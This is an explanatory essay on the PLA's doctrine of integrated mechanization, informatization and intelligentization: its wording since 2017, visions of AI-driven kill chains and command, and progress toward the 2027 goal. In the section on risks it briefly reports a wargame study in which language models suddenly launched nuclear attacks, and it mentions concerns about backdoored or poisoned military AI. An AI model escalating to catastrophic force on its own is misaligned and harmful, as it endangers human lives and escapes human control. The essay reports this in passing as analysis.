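# China's military doctrine of integrated mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

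## What is the doctrine, and how did it develop?

The integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (机械化信息化智能化融合发展) is the Chinese Communist Party's guideline for modernizing its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since 2020 the Party has told the PLA to acquire modern machines, link them through digital networks and build artificial intelligence into both at the same time. Earlier guidance had treated machines and networks largely as successive stages. Although "doctrine" in English usually means instructions for fighting, this guideline concerns how to build a force. PLA writers have also attached a theory of future war to it.

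The PLA comprises all of China's military services, including the army, navy and rocket force. It belongs to the Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. In *Report at 2017 19th Party Congress*, Xi (2017) described a structure in which the commission exercises overall leadership, regional theater commands run operations and the services develop capabilities. The commission's guidance on modernization therefore binds the whole force.

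Much of what outsiders know about that guidance comes from a small number of formal texts, whose exact wording matters. The most senior is the report that the general secretary delivers to the Party's national congress every five years on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee. It sets the policy that the rest of the system, including the PLA, then cites and carries out. Between congresses, the Central Committee adopts a proposal for each five-year plan. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the latest proposal "highly authoritative" and notes that the national legislature bases its more detailed plan outline on it. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, also holds study sessions at which an outside expert lectures and Xi then speaks. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasized Comprehensively Strengthening Military Governance* (2023), an annotated translation from a Washington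 think tank, treats these sessions as important signals of the leadership's priorities.

### The three processes

Mechanization (机械化) means equipping the force with engines and modern platforms such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. For example, a foot infantry unit mechanizes when it gets armoured carriers and self-propelled guns.

Informatization (信息化) means linking platforms, sensors and commanders through digital networks and data. For example, a patrol aircraft might spot a ship and send its position directly to a missile battery on shore, which then fires at a target its crew cannot see. The aircraft and missiles come from mechanization, and informatization adds the link between them.

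Intelligentization (智能化) means building AI and autonomy into weapons, command and support. A simple example is a drone whose software picks out a vehicle in its camera feed and follows it without a pilot steering.

Outside observers can easily misjudge whether a machine is intelligent or merely networked. *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness* (Liang, 2026) describes documentary footage of robotic "wolves" storming a beach with rocket launchers on their backs. These robots are an example of intelligentization if software chooses their route and finds their targets, but they are closer to informatization if a soldier steers each one over a radio link. The description does not make clear which is the case, and the same doubt applies to much equipment that Chinese official texts describe as both "unmanned" and "intelligent".

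Integrated development (融合发展) means pursuing the three processes together so that each advances the others.

### How the wording changed

Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, gave an official history of the guideline in the *People's Daily* on 26 November 2020. *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an issue of the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, translates the main passage. Xu wrote that the army's modernization goal in the 1950s was mainly mechanization, and that from the 1990s the goal was an informatized army that could win an informatized war. In 1997 Jiang Zemin, then the commission's chairman, set out a three-step plan, with steps ending in 2010, 2020 and the middle of the century. Official statements later tied the 2020 step to basic mechanization and major progress in informatization.

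By the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, the Party had endorsed military AI but had not yet told the PLA to merge it with mechanization and informatization. Writers sometimes trace the three-part formula to that congress, but the text of Xi's report does not support them. Xi set three aims for 2020: mechanization "basically achieved", informatization well advanced and strategic capabilities much improved. Intelligentization appears three paragraphs later, in a list of measures for raising combat capability, where Xi called on the PLA to "speed up development of intelligent military". The passage gives no deadline for intelligentization and does not tie it to the other two processes.

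China's defence white paper of July 2019 still treated mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as separate. It described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and conceded that the PLA had yet to complete mechanization. A reader in 2019 could fairly have concluded that intelligentization would follow once the earlier work was done.

That changed within about a year. On 30 July 2020 Xi presided over a Politburo study session on modernizing the military, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020). *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究*, by three Taiwanese officers (莊, 陳 and 徐, 2022), dates Xi's call to speed up the integrated development of the three processes to that day, and Pekingnology also identifies the July speech as the point when intelligentization joined the PLA's guidelines. The Central Committee put the formula into its proposal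 for the 14th Five-Year Plan, which it adopted in late October and published on 3 November. Two years later Xi repeated it in his *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022), which is the most authoritative kind of text the Party produces.

The doctrine is hard to follow in English because official translators have not translated its terms consistently. *外界关注解放军2020* (石, 武 and 马, 2020) quotes the 2020 informatization target from the white paper as 信息化建设取得重大进展. The English version of the 2017 congress report renders the same idea as "IT application has come a long way", which suggests routine office computing. The official English of 2022 restores "informatization" but translates intelligentization as "the application of smart technologies".

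| Chinese term | English in Xi's 2017 report | English in Xi's 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| 机械化 (mechanization) | mechanization | mechanization |
| 信息化 (informatization) | IT application | informatization |
| 智能化 (intelligentization) | intelligent military | application of smart technologies |

The word "intelligentization" does not appear in the English text of either report. The idea of informatization was decades old by 2017, but a search for the word in the English texts would suggest that the Party took it up later.

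### Why the Party wants all three at once

Xu's article called mechanization the base, informatization the leading process and intelligentization the direction. This means the PLA still needs hulls, engines and guns, and networks to coordinate them. Because the whole effort is heading toward AI, planners should buy and design equipment with it in mind now. Xu also claimed that pursuing intelligentization would advance the other two processes. In Pekingnology's translation, the PLA is to reach "highly developed mechanization and higher levels of informatization" along the way, which makes AI partly a tool for completing the earlier work.

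Wang Huaimin (王怀民, 2024), a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, gives a more theoretical account in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*. Wang describes a staircase in which gestation alternates with breakthrough, and each step both continues and disrupts the one below. The mechanized age produced the computer, and computing then took mechanized forces past a limit that better machinery alone could not have overcome. That led to the information age, which in turn produced AI, and Wang expects AI to overcome the limits of informatization in the same way.

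In Wang's account, the place of humans changes over this sequence. They are independent of the system when computers improve machines, inside it when AI improves networks, and above it in the stage after that. Wang also expects the three processes to coexist for a long time.

The PLA's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, gave more practical reasons on 1 December 2020 for not finishing one stage before starting the next. Pekingnology translates long extracts. One reason was that real wars already mix the stages. The paper observed that the war in Syria involved civilian pickup trucks and stealth aircraft, homemade rockets and precision cruise missiles. American and Russian forces, already networked and moving towards AI, shared the battlefield with mechanized Syrian and Turkish armies and with rebels who had little machinery. A force that prepares for one kind of war at a time would be poorly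 prepared for the mixed war it is likely to face.

The *PLA Daily* also argued that mechanization and informatization had run into problems that more machines and bandwidth would make worse. Machines had become so complex that people struggled to design and control them. Networks had produced an "information explosion" in which true and false data arrived together, faster than staffs could sort them. AI seemed to offer a solution because software can help control complicated machines and can sift data faster than any headquarters can.

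The second argument, about the bottleneck, seems better. The Syrian case shows that old and new weapons coexist, which is a reason to be ready for both but little help in deciding the order in which a country should build them. The bottleneck argument does help with that decision, because it implies that an army that puts off AI until its networks are complete would spend those years building networks that overwhelm their users.

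### Can a later starter overtake?

Supporters of integration also hope that, if AI resets the competition, a military that came late to tanks and data links might catch up with richer rivals, or pass them, without repeating every step they took. In November 2020 the defence ministry's spokesperson spoke of seizing "the initiative of the world's military revolution". In an article of 8 November quoted by Pekingnology, Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that the West had led earlier military revolutions but that the PLA's technological gap was not so large in this one.

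In the same passage, Wu acknowledged that the PLA's intelligentization had only just begun and that its mechanization and informatization were "not sufficient". Eighteen days later, the defence ministry announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization. Both statements can be true, since a force that is "basically" mechanized may still have plenty of old equipment. But the state's five-year plan, and then Xi in 2017, had set 2020 as the deadline, so an announcement in the last weeks of that year is weak evidence of the force's condition. No comparable announcement covered informatization, for which the 2020 target was major progress rather than completion.

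If Xu's formula is right, this considerably weakens the hope of overtaking, because an incomplete base limits what can be built on it. AI that finds targets needs sensors to supply the data, links to carry it, and weapons that can reach the target. Wang's staircase supports the same conclusion, since in it AI grows out of an advanced information age rather than replacing one. A defender of the hope could reply that Wang is describing the history of technology as a whole, and that a latecomer can adopt AI that others have already invented, much as countries without copper telephone lines went straight to mobile phones. That is a fair reply for software, but a weaker one for trained crews, reliable engines and communications that survive jamming, which a military can't acquire as software.

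Wu's evidence was the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in autumn 2020, when videos watched around the world showed drones destroying tanks and artillery one after another. The war does show that a fairly cheap new system can beat expensive old ones. But human operators on the ground controlled most of the armed drones, so the war is better evidence for networked, remotely piloted weapons than for AI.

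PLA writers have since expressed this doubt themselves. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), a 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary, argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability. It says that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command, not technology alone. If so, a small gap in AI technology could still leave a large gap in fighting power. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that integrated development may spare the PLA from building machines and networks it would soon have to rebuild for AI.

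### An old vehicle, upgraded

For equipment, the *PLA Daily* article of December 2020 proposed using AI to upgrade the control system, or "brain", of unmanned platforms gradually through five modes: direct human operation, human assistance, human authorization, full autonomy and machine self-adaptation. For older platforms, it claimed only that some could be operated remotely and work with crewed ones after upgrading. The extracts in Pekingnology name the five modes without defining them, so the following illustration applies the plain meaning of each label to an ageing tank.

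The tank starts as a product of mechanization, with a hull, an engine, a gun and a crew inside. Engineers then add cameras, motors on the controls and a radio link so that a soldier some distance away can drive it from a screen. This direct human operation requires informatization but hardly any AI. The newspaper's explicit claim about old platforms extends only about this far.

With human assistance, software does the routine driving. It holds the tank on a track and steers round ditches, and the soldier steps in when it gets stuck. One person might look after several vehicles this way. Under human authorization, the software also proposes actions, such as moving to a firing position or engaging a target, but a person must approve them. Under full autonomy, the soldier assigns a task and the tank carries it out without waiting for approval.

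A self-adaptive tank would also change its methods as conditions change. If jamming cut its link and a bridge on its route were down, it would find another way to do the job, perhaps one nobody had programmed.

This one vehicle involves all three processes, and it also shows the order of Xu's formula, since the software needs the sensors and the link, and these are of no use without a hull to control. Better software does not thicken the armour or make a forty-year-old gearbox reliable, so a fleet of upgraded tanks would still have the physical weaknesses of the original vehicles. The upgrade does take the crew out of danger and get some further use from equipment that the PLA already owns. Old vehicles might serve as scouts or decoys, for instance, where losing one matters little.

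### The wording in 2026

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reads its military part as prioritizing AI, unmanned systems and networks. The Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), repeats the 2020 formula unchanged, 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展, "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". The formula appears under a heading about reaching the PLA's 2027 centenary goal on schedule.

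More detailed instructions a few lines later call for the PLA to speed up development of unmanned and intelligent forces and the means to counter such forces, and to upgrade its traditional ones. The PLA is also to coordinate the construction and use of its network information system (the networks and data that connect its forces for joint operations) and make better use of data, in order to build an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系). The order to upgrade traditional forces fits the reading that mechanization was never quite finished.

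*New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, by the Taiwan-based defence analyst Tang, compares the military chapters of the five-year plans issued under Xi. It finds that the intelligentized military system, the development of data resources and the upgrading of traditional forces appear for the first time in the new plan. Most of the rest carries over from earlier plans. Tang takes this repetition as a sign that past policies fell short of the leadership's expectations, though new regulations accompany this plan and may make it harder for officers to comply only on paper.

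The phrase "intelligent military system" is older than the plan. In November 2020 the defence ministry's spokesperson described building such a system as a major trend among the world's armed forces. By 2026 the Party had made it a task for the PLA. On 30 July 2026, at another Politburo study session on military modernization, Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further development of the network information system. The purpose, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), was to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, uses "build" instead of "establish" but also includes "gradually". In the same speech, Xi asked the PLA to meet its 2027 goals but set no date for the intelligent military system.

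## What does the PLA mean by intelligentized warfare?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decision and action throughout the force, not just in a few drones. Wirth (2025) explains in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* how the idea grew out of earlier Chinese thinking. Mechanized war was a contest between platforms. Informatized war is a contest between networked systems, in which each side tries to paralyse the parts that hold the enemy's system together. Intelligentized war is a contest between algorithms.

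Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, gave a simpler account in a *PLA Daily* interview in July 2026. Zhang's example was early weather forecasting, in which machines stored and sent the data while people analyzed it by hand. An intelligent system can analyze the data itself, predict what comes next and act on the result.

### Where the idea came from, and how binding it is

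The *PLA Daily* ran essays on AI and future war in 2016. In one, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College described a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to keep up. By 2020, China's National Defense University covered the subject in its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. In a short commentary, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) interprets the 2020 edition as a decisive turn that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict.

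That reading probably gives the textbook too much authority. Wirth ranks the Party leadership's theory first in Chinese military thought, the Central Military Commission's strategy second and operational concepts from research institutes third. The latest official strategy documents still named "informationised local war" as the war to expect, and in 2025 Wirth judged that intelligentized warfare had not yet become a programmatic formula. In its binding texts, the Party tells the PLA to build intelligent forces, but individual officers and academics have done most of the public writing on how those forces would fight.

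A *PLA Daily* column on intelligentized warfare had run more than 70 installments by April 2023. Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the paper is the Central Military Commission's official newspaper and prints nothing without authorization. An essay there therefore expresses a view the institution permits, which carries less weight than an order but more than one officer's private opinion.

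### Three changes in how a force works

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng set out one such view in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of the combat system's intelligentized evolution"), published in the *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026. They describe three changes.

A traditional force fights with roughly the strength it built before the war. Sheng and colleagues expect an intelligentized force to keep learning, "offline" in peacetime and "online" in war. As it fights, it would collect data, update its algorithms, test them in simulation and send them back to the front. They conclude that a long war would favour whichever side learns faster, with the strong growing stronger and the weak weaker.

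Sheng and colleagues describe a shift from central control to action under preset rules. In the traditional structure, which they compare to a tree, reports go up level by level to a central headquarters and orders come back down the same way. They want commanders to do more of their work in advance, by writing common rules of engagement, limits on authority and instructions for coordination. Many "micro decision centres" could then sense, judge and act at the same time within those rules. The force should react faster and keep fighting even if it loses a headquarters.

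Human control becomes a human-machine partnership in which machines process data, monitor the battlefield and lead the most dangerous assaults, while people concentrate on strategy, risk and ethics. With a human in the loop, a system stops and waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it continues on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human outside the loop, it finishes the task without anyone supervising that particular action. Sheng and colleagues describe a move from approval to supervision, and think it may eventually put humans outside the loop.

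They also call the human the "final arbiter", which is hard to reconcile with being outside the loop. A person outside the loop cannot approve or reject a strike before it happens, and can only decide beforehand what the rules allow or change the rules afterwards.

Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, discussed the same difficulty more openly. Both work at the National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They asked whether commanders could give AI with human-level general intelligence the authority to fire. Without that authority, they thought, the AI would lose much of its power to deter, but granting it would mean letting machines decide on human life and death. They did not resolve the dilemma, though they insisted that AI must remain subject to human control.

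### Three stages

Sheng and colleagues expect the changes to arrive gradually. At first, the PLA adds AI to the existing force without altering its structure. It uses software for particular tasks while it gathers data, tests the technology and lets soldiers learn how far to trust it. Eventually the old structure becomes an obstacle, because faster analysis has limited use if the result still has to go up through every headquarters.

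The PLA then reorganizes the force around AI, with fewer levels of command, partial autonomy and units that combine land, sea, air and other forces. In the last stage, the system largely develops by itself, learning and adapting as it fights. Sheng and colleagues argue that greater autonomy requires more human rules and supervision, and doesn't simply mean removing people.

They give no dates for the stages. Reorganization begins once the use of AI passes a "critical point", which they do not define, so an outsider would struggle to tell which stage the PLA had reached. A unit with target-recognition software and an unchanged chain of command would clearly belong to the first stage.

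### One ship, two command designs

A hypothetical case, with invented figures, shows what the change in command design would involve. A PLA drone spots a ship 400 kilometres from the coast. A battery on shore can reach the ship with a missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour.

Under central command, an analyst at the drone's base studies the pictures and identifies an enemy destroyer. The analyst reports this to the theater command, where staff compare the report with satellite images and radio intercepts. They choose a missile battery and draft an order, the commander approves it, and it passes down the chain of command to the battery's crew.

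With preset rules, the commander does much of this work before the war. The rules might allow a strike only if the target is inside a marked zone, two sensors identify it as an enemy warship with 95 per cent confidence, and no civilian vessel is within five kilometres. Software on the drone identifies the ship, the network checks a second sensor, and a program assigns the battery. A supervisor has one minute to stop the strike.

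| Step | Central command | Preset rules |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the ship | 6 min | 10 sec |
| Check other sensors | 8 min | 40 sec |
| Choose a weapon | 7 min | 10 sec |
| Approve, or decline to veto | 3 min | 1 min |
| Pass the order down | 4 min | almost none |
| Prepare and launch | 2 min | 2 min |
| Missile flight | 27 min | 27 min |
| Judge the result | 5 min | 1 min |
| Total | 62 min | 32 min |

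The missile launches after 30 minutes in one design and after four minutes in the other. A ship sailing at 30 knots would cover about 28 kilometres in 30 minutes but less than four kilometres in four minutes, so the earlier launch leaves the missile a much smaller area to search. AI does not shorten the flight itself, which takes up most of the time in the faster chain.

Much of this time could be saved without delegation. If the PLA kept its central hierarchy but gave the staff the same software, identifying the ship, checking it and choosing a weapon would again take one minute in all, and the missile could launch after ten minutes. Preset rules matter more when there are many targets or communications fail. If forty ships appeared and one commander spent three minutes on each, the last approval would come after two hours. Forty batteries following preset rules could all act at once, but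 a supervisor with one minute to review all forty strikes could do little to check them.

Suppose the ship is a car ferry, and the drone's software misidentifies it as a landing ship. Under central command, the analyst, the staff and the commander each have a chance to notice the mistake. Under preset rules, the second sensor may run software trained on the same pictures and make the same mistake. The confidence score then passes the threshold, and the supervisor sees no sign of a problem. Every other drone with that software would misidentify similar ferries on the same day. If the program that assesses results recorded a destroyed landing ship, a force that retrains its software as results come in would train it on the error.

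Slow command is also dangerous, because after half an hour the destroyer may have left and a ferry may have taken its place. But that mistake affects one strike, whereas a fault in shared software can affect all of them.

### What PLA researchers are working on

Much of the published research concerns the steps in that table, which make up a kill chain: finding a target, striking it and judging the result. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. It found four ways in which the articles' writers hope to improve kill chains.

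One line of work aims to put AI into the individual steps, from spotting small targets and recognizing radar signals to guiding missiles and planning fire. Another aims to combine information from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, so that a commander no longer sees each in isolation. PLA authors also want groups of machines, especially drone swarms, to divide up tasks among themselves. These three all depend on the fourth, which is moving data despite jamming, delay and limited bandwidth.

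Two officers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command combined several of these ideas in what they called "order-dispatch" targeting. Headquarters would publish a list of targets without assigning a weapon to each. Software would then compare the available weapons and their expected damage, and assign the tasks much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

Wang and colleagues found firmer evidence that the PLA was using AI in logistics. Army, navy and air force units had reported using it to manage warehouses, and official media covered such work in detail. PLA authors also wrote about predicting equipment failures and sending supplies to the front in driverless vehicles. The review found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up decisions and help machines cooperate. There has been some sign of progress since then. In January 2026, state television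 reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarms in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. The trial does not show that a combat unit could do the same under jamming.

PLA authors acknowledge that the military lacks real data, particularly on underwater conditions and complex air combat, and that many officers do not know enough about AI to question its answers. They worry about backdoors and about enemies feeding false signals to the software. They also warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders stop considering anything the system has not suggested.

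The shortage of data weakens the claim that a learning force gains strength as a war goes on. The PLA would probably enter a war with little combat data, and an enemy with more recent experience could start with an advantage. Simulations and synthetic data can fill part of the gap, but their usefulness depends on how well their designers have guessed the enemy's behavior.

Welch, Broyles and colleagues reached a similar view of the PLA's progress in a July 2026 study for CNA, another American research organization. They distinguish a kill chain, which has one sequence of steps, from a kill web, which has several routes to the same target. In the ship example, a kill web would mean that an aircraft could take over if jamming silenced the shore battery. A kill mesh has so many routes that algorithms have to choose among them, which makes the force harder to disable but its behaviour harder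 to predict.

Most of the Chinese work that Welch and colleagues examined was conceptual. Almost half of the articles acknowledged civilian government or military funding, which suggests that the subject is a priority, but none described an operational kill web in detail. The PLA would keep such details secret, so their absence is only weak evidence that it has no operational kill web. Welch and colleagues note that American defence officials believe China has gone further than its publications show.

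Senior officers continue to promote the idea. In 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote about it in the journal *China Military Science*. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, Zhu wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu also treated cognitive warfare, the struggle over what people perceive and believe, as central to advanced combat power. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology described a more modest role for AI, helping commanders process information and draw up plans. The difference suggests that the PLA has not settled how much decision-making to automate.

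### Can the Party let go?

Acting under preset rules resembles mission command, in which subordinates make their own decisions within a superior's intent. RAND's *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) describes subordinates as acting within "preset, broad guidelines". Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) reports that RAND's researchers think decentralizing in this way would help the PLA withstand American attacks on its command centres.

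Wirth argues, however, that Xi's concentration of power and insistence on discipline undermine the mission command that PLA doctrine calls for. Officers at every level pass decisions upward. The PLA also has reason to hesitate before giving officers more freedom, because it uses the phrase "five incapables" for weak commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make timely decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises.

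Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly. They outline three futures: full adoption, partial adoption and continued central control. Partial adoption might be the most dangerous in a crisis, because some units could exceed their authority while headquarters had less control. Even with full adoption, the PLA's habit of micromanagement and its dual structure of Party and military command could leave frontline units with autonomy "in name only".

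One possible answer, from Sheng and colleagues, is that commanders keep control by writing the rules. This is plausible because software applies the limits it is given, and a headquarters can send the same limits to every battery. Mission command relies instead on the judgement of officers, who may have ambitions or doubts about the Party. The Party might therefore find it easier to delegate to machines than to people. In Mayer's reading, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* similarly treats AI as a way to speed up central decisions without giving subordinates more autonomy.

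But rules work only in situations their writers foresaw. In the ship case, a hospital ship escorted by a destroyer might fit none of the rules, and the system would have to refer the decision to a person. That person would need the judgement that the "five incapables" describe as missing, and would probably have had less practice using it. So preset rules may ease the Party's worry about loyalty, but they do much less to address its worry about competence.

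The *PLA Daily* has published more articles stating that human commanders must have final authority over AI. Lim searched the newspaper for key phrases and found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew quickly, so their share of all AI articles rose only from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. The count reflects what the newspaper is willing to print and cannot show how a unit would behave in combat.

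Lim also identifies a weakness in any system that relies on reports from lower ranks. Xi's purges of senior officers give their subordinates a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. A program that chose the shore battery because its records listed eight working missiles would lose its speed advantage if only three worked. The *PLA Daily* discusses faked data and poor training data, but Lim found no article that linked the purges to the data military AI would use. Systems that rely on cameras and radar are less exposed to this problem.

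### The risks PLA authors name

Sheng and colleagues end with three dangers, the first being that people often cannot see how an AI model reached its answer. Commanders might miss the model's misjudgements, engineers might not find the cause, and it might be unclear who was responsible. They propose testing systems throughout their life cycle, refusing to deploy any that fail a stability standard, and making each decision traceable. They also want human checks within the decision chain and an automatic return to human judgement when the system's confidence is low.

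These checks would use up some of the time that AI saves. The confidence trigger would also have failed to catch the ferry error, because the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Testing protects better against such errors, but only if the tests include ferries.

The second danger is cascading failure. Poisoned data, a cyberattack or a deliberately misleading image could disable or deceive one part of a connected force, and automated decisions could spread the damage. Sheng and colleagues want a distributed network with no single critical point, functions that can move between platforms, and AI monitors that isolate faulty parts. A distributed network would help if a missile destroyed a headquarters, but much less if the network's shared software had a flaw, unless the PLA used several independently built models. Sheng and colleagues do not propose this.

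The last danger is an arms race and loss of control. Sheng and colleagues warn that military AI spreads easily, and that highly autonomous offensive weapons could make wars easier to start and misjudgements more likely. Wang and colleagues had found little PLA writing on escalation or uncontrollable AI up to mid-2025. One exception was Rong and Hu, who cited a wargame study in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks".

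Sheng and colleagues call for two safeguards, ultimate human control and a widely supported international framework with red lines for military AI. They do not specify which weapons the red lines would forbid, or whether ultimate control requires a person to approve each strike. Under their account of command, a person who wrote the rules months before a strike might count as having ultimate control.

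## What must the PLA achieve by 2027, and how far has it got?

The Party has told the PLA to reach its "centenary goal" by 2027, a hundred years after the PLA's founding. The Central Committee announced the goal in October 2020, at the meeting that adopted the formula of integrated development. According to the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Central Military Commission had set the goal internally in late 2019.

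The defence ministry's spokesperson explained the goal only in general terms in November 2020, saying the PLA was to speed up the integrated development of the three processes and the modernization of its theory, organization, personnel and weapons. Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress made reaching the goal on schedule a strategic task. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, lists a stronger "system of strategic deterrence" among that report's military aims for the next five years.

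The 2027 goal precedes two others, which are to "basically" complete the PLA's modernization by 2035 and to make it a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, therefore calls 2027 a "waypoint to a waypoint" (Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*).

China has published no measurable criteria for 2027, so outsiders don't know what share of units should have AI, how fast a kill chain should run or what test a joint command must pass. Classified criteria probably exist, since planners need targets to budget for. But without public ones, the Party can declare success by whatever standard it chooses, much as it announced "basic" mechanization in the last weeks of 2020. According to the plenum communiqué in the *PLA Daily*, the next Party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, which will give the Party a political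 reason to declare success.

### How the Pentagon interprets the goal

The PLA has linked the 2027 goal to three "strategic capabilities". The Chinese terms are vague, and the Pentagon has tried to work out what each would require.

| Capability | The Department of War's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Strategic decisive victory (战略决胜) | Winning a war at acceptable cost, probably over Taiwan and with American involvement |
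| Strategic counterbalance (战略制衡) | Deterring or restraining American intervention, partly with nuclear weapons |
| Strategic deterrence and control (战略慑控) | Keeping other countries from joining the war or taking advantage of it |

The executive summary of the Pentagon's report states that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The supporting chapter says only that the PLA "probably" uses a Taiwan war as its measure of decisive victory, and that this "likely" means being credibly able to prevail. The chapter's more cautious wording is easier to defend because China has not published the requirements.

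None of the three capabilities measures the PLA's progress in AI. The PLA could deter American intervention with missiles while most of its AI was still experimental, or it could put AI into many units and still be unable to take Taiwan. AI is connected to these capabilities because the PLA hopes to use it, along with large amounts of data, to help joint forces find and strike weak points in the American military system. The Department of War describes this approach, "multi-domain precision warfare", as the PLA's core operational concept.

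The 2027 deadline is for building military capability, not for invading Taiwan. The decision to fight would depend on events in Taiwan, the likely American response and the cost to China's economy. Chinese media have linked the 2027 goal to bringing Taiwan's leaders to negotiate on Beijing's terms, which a credible threat might achieve without a landing. Erickson lists the four main options in the Pentagon's report as coercion short of war, a campaign of missile and air strikes, a blockade and an amphibious invasion. If Taiwan declared independence, China's leaders might decide to fight even if the PLA had missed the deadline.

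The Pentagon released this assessment on 23 December 2025, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Erickson notes that much of the assessment's data stops in late 2024 or early 2025, so it largely describes the PLA of about two years ago.

### Missiles, money and parades

The clearest progress is in missiles and nuclear forces. According to Erickson's summary of the Pentagon's findings, China has more than 600 operational nuclear warheads and could have over a thousand within the decade. It has probably loaded more than 100 silos with intercontinental missiles. Its satellites and radars can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert commanders within three to four minutes. Its conventional strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles from the mainland.

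Most of this is mechanization and informatization. A missile in a silo can deter an enemy without any AI, and an early-warning network mainly needs good sensors and fast links.

CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a Washington consultancy's estimate, published in December 2026, that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. But corruption can leave the PLA with less or worse equipment than it paid for.

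The PLA has displayed its unmanned equipment more openly than its software. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, it showed four-legged robots, large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighters. Documentary footage released for Army Day in 2026 shows robotic "wolves" crossing a beach. The parade and the footage show that the PLA has at least a few of these machines, but not how many units have them or how well they would work under jamming.

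### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement notices give a better idea of what the PLA wants from AI. A PLA unit that needs equipment or research can publish a request for proposal, which invites suppliers to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese originals.

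They define "AI-related" broadly, counting virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing as well as language and vision models, so the total is weak evidence of how many AI weapons the PLA wants. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and chips to later studies.

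Within that scope, the PLA wanted software to help commanders make decisions, find targets, combine data from different sensors, watch people and influence opinion. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne platforms at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, build a library of fake samples and replace people's faces in videos. Other requests were for AI that could produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and identify them.

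Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. CSET, which published the study, takes this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. It also says the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, which fits the complaints about the "five incapables".

A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, but not that a company delivered one, that it worked or that a combat unit now uses it. It may even point to a gap in capability, since a navy that could already reliably identify small underwater objects would have less reason to ask for help.

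The sample also leaves out classified purchases. The PLA aimed the notices especially at companies that had not worked with it before, so the sample probably contains less about what the established state arms makers are building. It may therefore miss the PLA's most advanced systems, and it may include many projects that failed. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique or task, because some notices were vague and others covered several techniques or tasks. Other researchers would struggle to check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

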